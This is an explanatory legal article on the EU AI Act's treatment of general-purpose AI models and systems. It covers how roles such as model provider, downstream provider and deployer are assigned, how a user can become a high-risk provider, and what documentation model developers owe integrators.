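# General-purpose AI systems and downstream providers under the EU AI Act

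## Telling a model from a system, and a downstream provider from a user

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and gives firms duties according to their role in making, selling or using AI. Products built on large language models typically involve three firms. One trains a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers used to turn a prompt into text, code or images. Another builds a product around that model, such as a chat window or a tool that checks contracts. The third is a customer that uses the product in its business. In the Act's terms, the trainer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the builder is the provider of an AI system and also a "downstream provider", and the customer is a deployer. A single company can hold all of these roles at once.

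The legislators gave their reasons for regulating models separately from products in *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They wanted legal certainty, and they distinguished models from AI systems because models are essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The separation also has a practical basis, since the same model may be used in many products, and the firms that build those products usually cannot see how its developer trained or tested it.

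The distinction between models and systems came late in the drafting. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt only with AI systems and sorted them largely by intended purpose, which left no obvious place for software with no particular purpose. In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a category of "general purpose AI system" to its version. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties on suppliers of "foundation models", the components underlying such systems. The final text replaces that term with "general-purpose AI model", gives the model its own chapter of duties, and defines the general-purpose AI system separately. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the result as a parallel regime for models, which lawmakers added to a framework centred on system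 providers. This partly explains why the two sets of definitions fit together imperfectly.

### The definitions, piece by piece

Articles 3(63), 3(66) and 3(68), which define the general-purpose AI model, the general-purpose AI system and the downstream provider, have not changed since 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many other parts of the Act from 27 July 2026. Its only changes to the list of definitions were to reword "safety component" and add entries for small and mid-sized companies.

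Article 3(63), as given on the *Article 3* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Training on large amounts of data with self-supervision (a method in which the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data) is an example and not a condition, because the definition introduces it with the word "including". The definition applies however the developer supplies the model. Recital 97 lists software libraries, direct download, physical copies and APIs (interfaces through which other software sends requests to the model). The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until the developer places them on the market, which means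 first supplying them commercially in the EU, whether paid or free.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicator of whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose. Its training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual arithmetic steps), and it must be able to generate language, as text (including code) or speech, or else images or video from text. The compute threshold is based on recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can reflect both. On the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word),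 a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The indicator can mislead in both directions, and where it does, whether a model is general-purpose depends on its capabilities. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the indicator because it outputs text, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow task. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only read text aloud or only compose songs from lyrics. A chess engine or a weather model does not meet the indicator at any size. The examples are not wholly consistent, since an image upscaler supposedly meets the indicator although it starts from an image, not text, but it is not general-purpose either way. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. Such cases may matter more as developers get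 more capability out of less compute.

CERRE objects that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, and doubts that compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for estimating a model's risk. The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as fairly easy for developers to estimate. The objection is weaker for the 10^23 threshold, which is only indicative. The guidelines that set it do not bind model providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on models and has said it will apply its own interpretation, so a developer who departs from the guidelines should be ready to justify doing so.

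Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system must be "based on" a general-purpose AI model and have the capability "to serve a variety of purposes". The Act doesn't explain "based on", but on an ordinary reading it covers both a system that runs its own copy of the model and one that calls the model over an API. Under *Recital 100*, the system must have the capability to serve a variety of purposes because the model is integrated into it. A system that contains a general-purpose model therefore doesn't meet the definition if its builder has limited it to a single purpose.

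The word "capability" makes this a different test from "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) ties to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose a firm advertises an invoice tool that is a chat box and will also write a wedding speech on request. The tool has one intended purpose but is arguably capable of serving others, and the Act sets no standard for how firmly a builder must block those other uses.

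Taken literally, the definition's closing words, "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems", require both, which would exclude a chat assistant that no other software can connect to. Recital 100 says instead that the system can be used directly "or" it may be integrated. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help interpret one, and the looser reading fits the evident aim better, because otherwise a provider could take its assistant out of the category by switching off an API.

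Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops or commissions a system or model and, under their own name or trademark, places it on the market, paid or free. For systems, but not models, "putting into service" is an alternative to placing on the market, which matters for in-house tools. The definition of a downstream provider is wider than the name suggests, because it refers to any AI model, so a firm whose product contains a small image classifier qualifies. It also applies whether the model comes from another firm or from the provider itself, so a developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot is also a downstream provider.

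When the model comes from outside the firm, the definition describes it as "provided by another entity based on contractual relations". That wording fits a paid API with terms of service better than it fits open weights. Open weights are the trained numbers of a model that its developer has published for download, and a firm that downloads them signs nothing and may never deal with the developer. The European Commission describes an open licence as a grant of permissions under specified terms that users have to follow, and national laws differ on whether accepting such a licence makes a contract.

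The safer reading is that the firm is still a downstream provider. The phrase about contracts follows the words "regardless of whether", which normally widen a rule, and there is little reason to treat a firm that uses a free model differently from one that pays for the same model. The classification has little practical effect, because duties for systems apply to the "provider" defined in Article 3(3), who needs no contract with anybody. The model developer's duty to supply information also refers to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model, rather than using the defined term "downstream provider".

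The Act calls a user a "deployer", which Article 3(4) defines as anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A model has no deployer in this sense. The European Commission's Service Desk explains in its published answers that the rules on general-purpose models regulate only the provider.

### Six questions and four products

The definitions can be worked through in this order:

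1. What model is at the core, and can it competently do a wide range of distinct tasks? More than 10^23 FLOP plus language, text-to-image or text-to-video output points to yes.
2. Who developed or commissioned that model and first supplied it on the EU market under its own name, alone or inside a product? That firm is the model's provider.
3. Has anyone joined the model to other parts, such as a user interface? If not, there is no AI system yet and the questions end here.
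4. Can the resulting system itself serve a variety of purposes? If so, and if the model is general-purpose, it is a general-purpose AI system.
5. Who developed or commissioned the system and then supplied it, or took it into its own use, under its own name? That firm is the system's provider and, since there is a model inside, a downstream provider.
6. Who uses the system in its work? That is the deployer.

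Four products on the same large language model give these results:

| Product | Model or system | General-purpose AI system? | Role of the firm behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat assistant | System | Yes | Downstream provider; also the model's provider if it developed the model |
| Invoice reader | System | No | Downstream provider |
| Bare API to the model | Model, on the better reading | No | Model provider |
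| Staff tool on another firm's API | System | Depends on what it can do | Downstream provider and deployer |

Under *Recital 97*, a developer that integrates its own model into a system it markets has also placed the model on the market. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. The standard case is a chat assistant, whose developer cannot avoid the rules on models by offering only the assistant.

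The invoice reader takes in a document and returns the supplier, the date and the amount due. Nobody can use it for anything else, so it is an AI system but not a general-purpose one. The model inside it is still general-purpose. The Commission's transcriber example does not apply here, because it concerns a model trained for one task, and the invoice reader uses a broad model. The model's developer remains its provider, and the firm that makes the reader is a downstream provider even though its product is not a general-purpose system.

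A company that sells only API access to a model is a model provider, because Recital 97 and the European Commission's guidelines both list APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. Anyone who builds a system on the API becomes the provider of that system.

Firms are most likely to mistake their role when they build a tool for their own staff. Suppose a company pays for API access, connects the model to its personnel handbook, adds a chat page with the company's name on it, and opens it to employees. The company is a provider because it has developed a system and put it into service under its own name, even though it sells nothing and may well think of itself as a customer of the model's developer. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. The company is also a deployer because its staff use the tool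 under its authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), gives a similar example of an organisation that has several roles because it develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes.

If the company had bought its employees licences for a finished assistant, it would only be a deployer. The European Commission's Service Desk confirms that an employer who gives employees licences for a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and does not need to check its compliance.

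The Act's exemption for internal use also does not help a company that builds a staff tool. Recital 97 exempts "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. But this exemption is for a firm running its own model, and it lifts only the duties for models, not those for systems. The company's duties as a provider depend on how the tool is used. They may be very light for a handbook search, but would be greater for a tool that ranks job applicants.

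### Where the line is unclear

All of this assumes that one can tell where the model ends, but the Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models. Developers' own usage doesn't clarify the boundary. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

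Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts. They start from three properties in the OECD's 2024 account of AI models (a core component for inference, with parameters that change in training and usually stay fixed after deployment) and reduce them to a test of whether something is a component and consists of trained parameters. Model weights meet this test, as does an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a firm trains and attaches to an existing model. A system prompt (the standing instructions a builder gives the model) does not, nor does a database that the system searches for relevant text. Connecting the handbook to the staff tool therefore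 changes only the system, whereas training an adapter on the handbook changes the model. If the company trains an adapter, it also has to determine whether it has done enough to become a model provider itself, for which the Commission uses a one-third criterion.

A bare API is harder to classify. Its customers never receive any parameters; they send requests to a server, where software around the model takes the input, applies default settings, perhaps runs a safety filter, and returns the output. This software closely resembles the interface that, under this proposal, distinguishes a system from a model. Applied literally, the definition would make every hosted API a system and its seller a system provider, contrary to the clear sense of Recital 97. Sun and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a firm whose product clearly contains a model keeps the model provider's duties whatever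 else it bundles in, because packaging does not change the model. That leaves open whether the seller also has duties for a system. Filters are also hard to classify, because the paper allows in one place that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model and in another treats output filters as system components. As the law stands, the recital is the better guide and a bare API is a model, though an API that comes with web search, stored memory and code execution is hard to call bare.

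The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, including all later versions. A new release is therefore often not a new model. This approach does not determine whether a filter or a prompt is part of the model.

The outer edge of a system is no clearer. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a single system could include every connected device, or each function could be its own system, and that the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system do not address the issue. In a September 2026 briefing, the firm still found a "fundamental lack of clarity" around many key definitions (Slaughter and May, 2026). This matters for the staff tool, because a company can do more than buy licences but less than build an application, for example by giving a ready-made assistant a page of instructions and some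 files. Whether it has then developed its own system or only set up someone else's depends on where the first system ends, which the Act's definitions do not settle.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out series of actions rather than only answering, are not a separate category under the Act. According to the European Commission's Service Desk, an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose AI model and will count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says only "typically" because "agent" has no legal definition, and it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Sun and colleagues agree that agents are clearly systems, since they combine a model with components such as memory, planning modules and tools. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model and markets it is therefore a downstream provider. Whether the agent is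 also a general-purpose AI system depends on its range. An agent that will operate a whole computer on request very probably qualifies, but one that can only book meeting rooms does not.

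## Working out which firm owes which duties

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model has the duties in Chapter V, and the provider of an AI system has the duties for systems. A firm that is both has both sets of duties. A downstream provider that builds on another firm's model without modifying it therefore has no duties under Chapter V, even if its product depends heavily on that model.

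Chapter V requires the provider of a model to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that integrate the model, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

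### Which firm is the model's provider

A developer that markets its own model inside its own product is the provider of both the model and the product. If the developer instead supplies the model to an integrator in the EU, that supply places the model on the market. The developer then owes the Chapter V duties whether or not the integrator finishes a product, and the integrator owes only the duties for the system it builds. A company that only hosts an online repository does not become the provider of the models that others upload to it.

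The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also cover models supplied outside the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Korean software company, which builds it into a writing app and launches the app in the EU. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the day the app is, and regards the developer as the model's provider, even if the developer has never dealt with anyone in Europe. The developer can avoid this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the Korean company launches the app there despite the exclusion, it becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

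That last result fits the Act's wording badly, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as one that develops a model or has one developed, and the Korean company has done neither. The Commission justifies the result by the aim that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply with the Act, but a court could find that the definition does not cover this case. The result is also harsh in practice, because the company would have to document the training of a model it did not train and summarise data it has probably never seen. It could hardly comply without the developer's help, so a clear exclusion may in effect bar it from selling the product in the EU.

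Under the guidelines, a company can also place a model on the market by using it internally, unless that use falls within Recital 97's exemption. An insurer that trains a general-purpose model and uses it only to tidy up minutes of internal meetings would owe nothing under Chapter V. If it uses the model to assess customers' claims, which affects their rights, it is a model provider, even though nobody outside the company has access to the model. This reading is odd because the Act defines "placing on the market" in terms of supply, but the exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never counted.

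### When a general-purpose system is high-risk

The heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk systems. That status depends on what a system is for, so a general-purpose AI system is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.

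The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Deployers of these systems have lighter duties, including following the provider's instructions, overseeing the system's use and keeping its logs for at least six months.

Since intended purpose comes from the provider's own materials, it is hard to determine for an assistant advertised for almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. Its intended purpose would then include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use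 in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this "may set a high bar" for providers.

The draft uses foreseeability to widen the intended purpose, but it also explains that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. A provider that never mentions recruitment could therefore argue that ranking job applicants is a use it could foresee but did not intend. Presumably, though, a firm that sells an assistant for every kind of office work intends this use too. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version, which will not be binding either.

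### How a user becomes a provider

The firm that built a high-risk system does not always remain its provider. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- (a) puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- (b) makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk; or
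- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Point (c) requires no technical change to the original system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and the assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's purpose.

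Point (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so its effect depends heavily on the draft guidelines. If an assistant's provider has properly excluded recruitment, a customer that uses it for recruitment becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the provider has not excluded recruitment, then on the Commission's draft reading the assistant was high-risk from the start, so its original provider keeps the duties and the customer is only a deployer.

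Point (b) depends instead on whether a change is a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current definition in Article 3(23). A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

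Schnurr applies this to a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its job adverts, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Any of these could change how the tool treats different groups of applicants. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. It would then remain the provider but might have to repeat its assessment.

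The test for substantial modification requires an earlier assessment for comparison, and a general-purpose system that is not high-risk has never had one. Point (c) therefore depends only on purpose, which works poorly for AI agents. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to a company's systems may contribute to a high-risk activity even if nobody decided to use it for that. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

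### Marking, and the dates that now apply

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The rule expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, whatever their purpose. The duty belongs to the system's provider, so an integrator owes it even if the model's developer offers no tool for marking. An open-source licence does not remove the duty, because Article 2(12) keeps systems covered by Article 50 within the Act.

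The Commission adopted final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's summary, they allow some output to go unmarked. One example is strictly technical output in industry that only a few professionals see and that stays inside the company. Another is content that people consume as the system generates it, if marking is not technically feasible and the audience knows it is AI-generated. By the end of July, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on the transparency duties, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

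The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 111(4), added by the Digital Omnibus, limits the December date to these older systems, although Mayer Brown gives it for marking in general.

High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 25 follows the same dates, so a firm that repurposes an assistant for recruitment does not yet become the provider of a high-risk system. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

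### Who supervises

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. For systems the default supervisor is a national market surveillance authority, and Article 75(1), as the Omnibus amended it, sets out when the AI Office takes over. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The same holds if the two providers belong to one undertaking, which roughly means a group of companies run as a single business. National authorities keep the following systems even then:

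- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, under point 2 of Annex III;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice, under point 8 of Annex III.

The AI Office also supervises any system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, whoever developed the model. These exceptions do not apply to those systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions use.

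National authorities supervise independent integrators. Two rival products built on the same model can therefore have different supervisors if the model's developer sells one and an unrelated company sells the other. A national authority that suspects the developer's product of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. Deployers stay under national supervision unless they are the system's provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

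The exceptions fit poorly with the draft guidelines on high-risk systems. If a general assistant counts as intended for every high-risk use that its provider has not excluded, those uses would include critical infrastructure and the courts. The developer's assistant would then seem to fall partly outside the AI Office's competence, although such assistants are obvious candidates for a single central supervisor.

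### Three firms and one model

Suppose developer A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over an API. A also offers its own general assistant. Integrator B, an unrelated company, uses the API to build a CV-screening tool, which it sells to employers under its own name. Customer C, also unrelated, buys licences for A's assistant and sets it up to rank applicants for jobs at C. All of A's materials exclude high-risk uses, and neither B nor C changes the model.

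| Firm and role | Duties now | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, provider of the model | Chapter V | Chapter V | AI Office |
| A, provider of the assistant | Marking; telling users that they are dealing with AI | The same, without high-risk duties | AI Office |
| B, provider of the CV tool | Marking of any text it generates | Marking; high-risk provider duties | National authority |
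| C, user of A's assistant for ranking | Deployer only | High-risk provider and deployer duties | National authority, on the better reading |

Anyone who provides or deploys a system must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it.

B is a provider because it developed a new system and sells it under its own name. If B had built its tool on A's finished assistant, it would still be a provider, but under Article 25(1)(c), which changes what help it can demand from A. C becomes a provider even though it sells nothing and writes no code. This is true whether or not C's set-up counts as a new system, because Article 25(1)(c) applies if it does not.

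Which authority supervises C is less certain than the table suggests. A developed both the model and the assistant, so a literal reading of Article 75(1) points to the AI Office. But once C has changed the assistant's purpose, A is no longer the provider of that system, so the model and the system have different providers. The recitals to the Omnibus also leave national authorities to supervise deployers that are outside the developer's own undertaking.

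If A instead advertised its assistant as suitable for all personnel work, A would owe the high-risk duties itself, and C would be a deployer.

The position is also less clear if C has not set anything up and its recruiters occasionally ask the assistant to summarise or compare CVs. Schnurr considers it an open question whether such use changes the intended purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas. According to Mayer Brown's account of the draft guidelines, the exemption can cover directing a person to relevant data, as a preparatory task, but not making a specific recommendation or evaluation, because that plays a decisive role. The exemption also never covers profiling, which includes assessing someone's personal aspects. A plain summary of a CV may therefore be exempt, but a comparison that identifies the better candidate probably would not be.

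### Control, capability and avoidance

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties along this chain should depend on who controls the relevant aspect of the AI, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who is able to act. Teichmann finds that the Act largely matches these principles and proposes them as a guide for unclear cases. The principles explain A and B's duties fairly well, because only A can document how it trained the model, while B chose to use it on job applicants and can test how it performs on them.

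The principles are less useful for C, because one firm has control and another has capability. C controls how the assistant is used but cannot see how it works, and Teichmann accepts that a company using a closed model over an API cannot explain the model's inner workings. Article 25(1)(c) assigns the duties by control, so they fall on C, and other parts of Article 25 are meant to make up for what C lacks by requiring suppliers to cooperate. Similarly, the integrator that sells a model in the EU against the developer's wishes controls the model's entry to the market and almost nothing else about it. Teichmann's framework does not rank the principles, so in such cases one has to decide which comes first.

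The provider role depends partly on declared purposes and written assessments, so firms also have reason to draft these in ways that keep them out of that role. Schnurr observes that a vendor of a high-risk system can choose strategically how broadly to scope its first conformity assessment. A broad assessment allows for many later changes, which customers can then make without becoming providers. A narrow one costs the vendor less but leaves more customers at risk of becoming providers when they change the system.

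The transitional rules also give vendors an incentive to launch early and then present each update as minor. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the Omnibus's recitals, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Presenting updates as minor would be harder for the vendor of a product built on a language model, who will want to replace the model regularly.

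The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so the concern about avoidance rests so far on incentives rather than cases. Schnurr worries more that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although the views are Schnurr's own. The worry is reasonable for a recruiter who asks an assistant to shorten a CV, but much less so for a firm like C, which has deliberately made ranking applicants a standing use of the assistant.

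## What the model provider must tell the integrator

In the example of the three firms, integrator B will have to meet the high-risk duties for its CV-screening tool from December 2027, although it did not train and cannot inspect the model inside the tool. Two parts of the Act entitle B to information from A, the model's developer. Article 53(1)(b) has applied since August 2025 and covers general-purpose models regardless of what others build on them. Article 25 also requires cooperation and written agreements for high-risk systems, but it does not apply yet.

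### The file for integrators

Article 53(1)(b), which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to providers of AI systems "who intend to integrate" the model. Intention is enough, so a firm can ask for the documentation while it is still choosing between models. A deployer that only uses a finished product has no right to the documentation under this provision.

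The documentation must give the integrator a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable the integrator to meet its own duties under the Act. Recital 101 also mentions duties under "other regulations", but the article does not, so an integrator probably cannot insist on information it needs only for, say, data protection law.

*Annex XII* sets the minimum contents. The general description of the model must cover:

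- the tasks the provider intends it to perform, and the type and nature of systems that can integrate it;
- the acceptable use policies;
- the release date and the methods of distribution;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, where applicable;
- the versions of relevant software, where applicable;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the modality (text, images and so on) and format of inputs and outputs;
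- the licence.

The provider must also describe the model's elements and development, including:

- the technical means that integration requires, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools;
- the modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the length of text the model can take in at once;
- the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including its type, its provenance and how the provider curated it.

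None of these items is a test result, an error rate or a known weakness. But the list is only a minimum, and a provider that completes every item could still breach Article 53(1)(b) if the integrator cannot understand the model's limitations from the result. This is hard to enforce because the Act doesn't define a "good understanding". The Commission could close the gap by amending the annex, which Article 53(6) allows it to do in light of technological developments (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

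The duty is "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This is better read as limiting how much detail the provider gives under each listed item than as letting it withhold an item entirely, because otherwise the list would not be a minimum. Article 53(7) also requires recipients to keep the information confidential, which weakens the case for withholding it.

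Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to keep a fuller file for the authorities, covering the model's training and testing process and the results of its evaluation. Annex XI sets the file's minimum contents, which also include design choices, measures to detect bias, training compute and energy use. The AI Office can request this file, for itself or for a national authority, but an integrator cannot. The provider's copyright policy must respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Integrators can read the summary of the training content, which is public.

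### The Code of Practice and its form

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that do not sign it must show the Commission by other means how they comply and, according to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, may receive more requests for information.

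Signatories can put everything into a single *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each field for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. It divides the main subjects as follows:

| Subject | For integrators | For authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | The exact number (AI Office) |
| Use | Intended or restricted uses; suitable types of system | – |
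| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software | – |
| Training data | Type, provenance and curation | How the provider obtained it; amount; languages and regions; checks for bias |
| Training process | – | Main stages and reasons for design choices |
| Compute and energy | – | Training compute, energy use and compute for running the model |

The form gives integrators less than the Act requires in one respect, because it provides only a range where Annex XII requires the "number of parameters". This will rarely matter in practice. It matters more that the form has no field for test results in any column, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires evaluation results in the authorities' file. A separate chapter of the Code covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk.

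Signatories of the Code must publish contact details through which integrators can request the documentation. They must also answer requests for additional information, so far as the integrator needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They have 14 days to do so, "save for exceptional circumstances". The Act itself sets no time limit, so an integrator whose supplier has not signed the Code cannot rely on this one. The Code applies the reservation for trade secrets to the additional information but not to the fields marked for integrators, which supports the narrower reading of that reservation in the Act.

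According to the form's introduction, providers should make the fields meant for integrators available "proactively", but in practice an integrator may have to ask for them. OpenAI has a request form for model documentation on its *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page, and Google takes inquiries from authorities and downstream providers through its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page.

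Signatories update the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model went on the market. Since the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, the ten years presumably start when the first version is released.

### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from both documentation duties, including the duty to provide documentation to integrators. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model must give integrators the same documentation as the developer of a closed one.

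A model counts as "open" only if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. In the European Commission's view, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The licence may require attribution, and it may exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights if those restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

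The provider must not monetise the model either. This condition comes from recital 103, not Article 53(2) itself, which makes it somewhat easier to contest. The Commission interprets it broadly. Charging for commercial use counts as monetisation, and so does offering the model only on the provider's own site if users have to pay or see advertisements there. Requiring users' personal data for access also counts, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version if the model itself stays free.

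The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the inputs and outputs, the capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integration. An integrator of an exempt model should therefore find a public description of the model's limitations, which Annex XII does not list as a separate item. Article 53 gives the integrator no right to ask the provider for more.

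### Cooperation and written agreements under Article 25

Article 25(2) applies when one firm takes over another's role as provider of a high-risk system. The original provider ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with its successor. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 kept this general duty and added a list of what it includes, where relevant:

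- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which sets out the duties of high-risk providers;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This would be much more useful to an integrator than Annex XII, but an original provider does not have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The 2024 text released such a provider from handing over documentation, and the amended text adds that it does not have to cooperate either. Customer C set up A's assistant to rank applicants despite A's exclusion, so it has no claim under Article 25(2). B has no claim either, because Article 25(2) binds the original provider of a system, and B took only a model from A.

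Article 25(3), which the Omnibus did not amend, covers high-risk AI systems that are safety components of products, such as lifts, regulated by the laws in Section A of Annex I. The product's manufacturer counts as the provider of the AI system if the system is placed on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or is put into service under that name after the product is on the market. Such a manufacturer needs information from its suppliers just as B does.

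B has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies parts of it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act. The 2024 text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the Omnibus added "AI model" to this list. Before that, a model's developer could have argued that it supplied none of the things listed, although the argument was weak because the same paragraph's open-source exception already mentioned general-purpose AI models.

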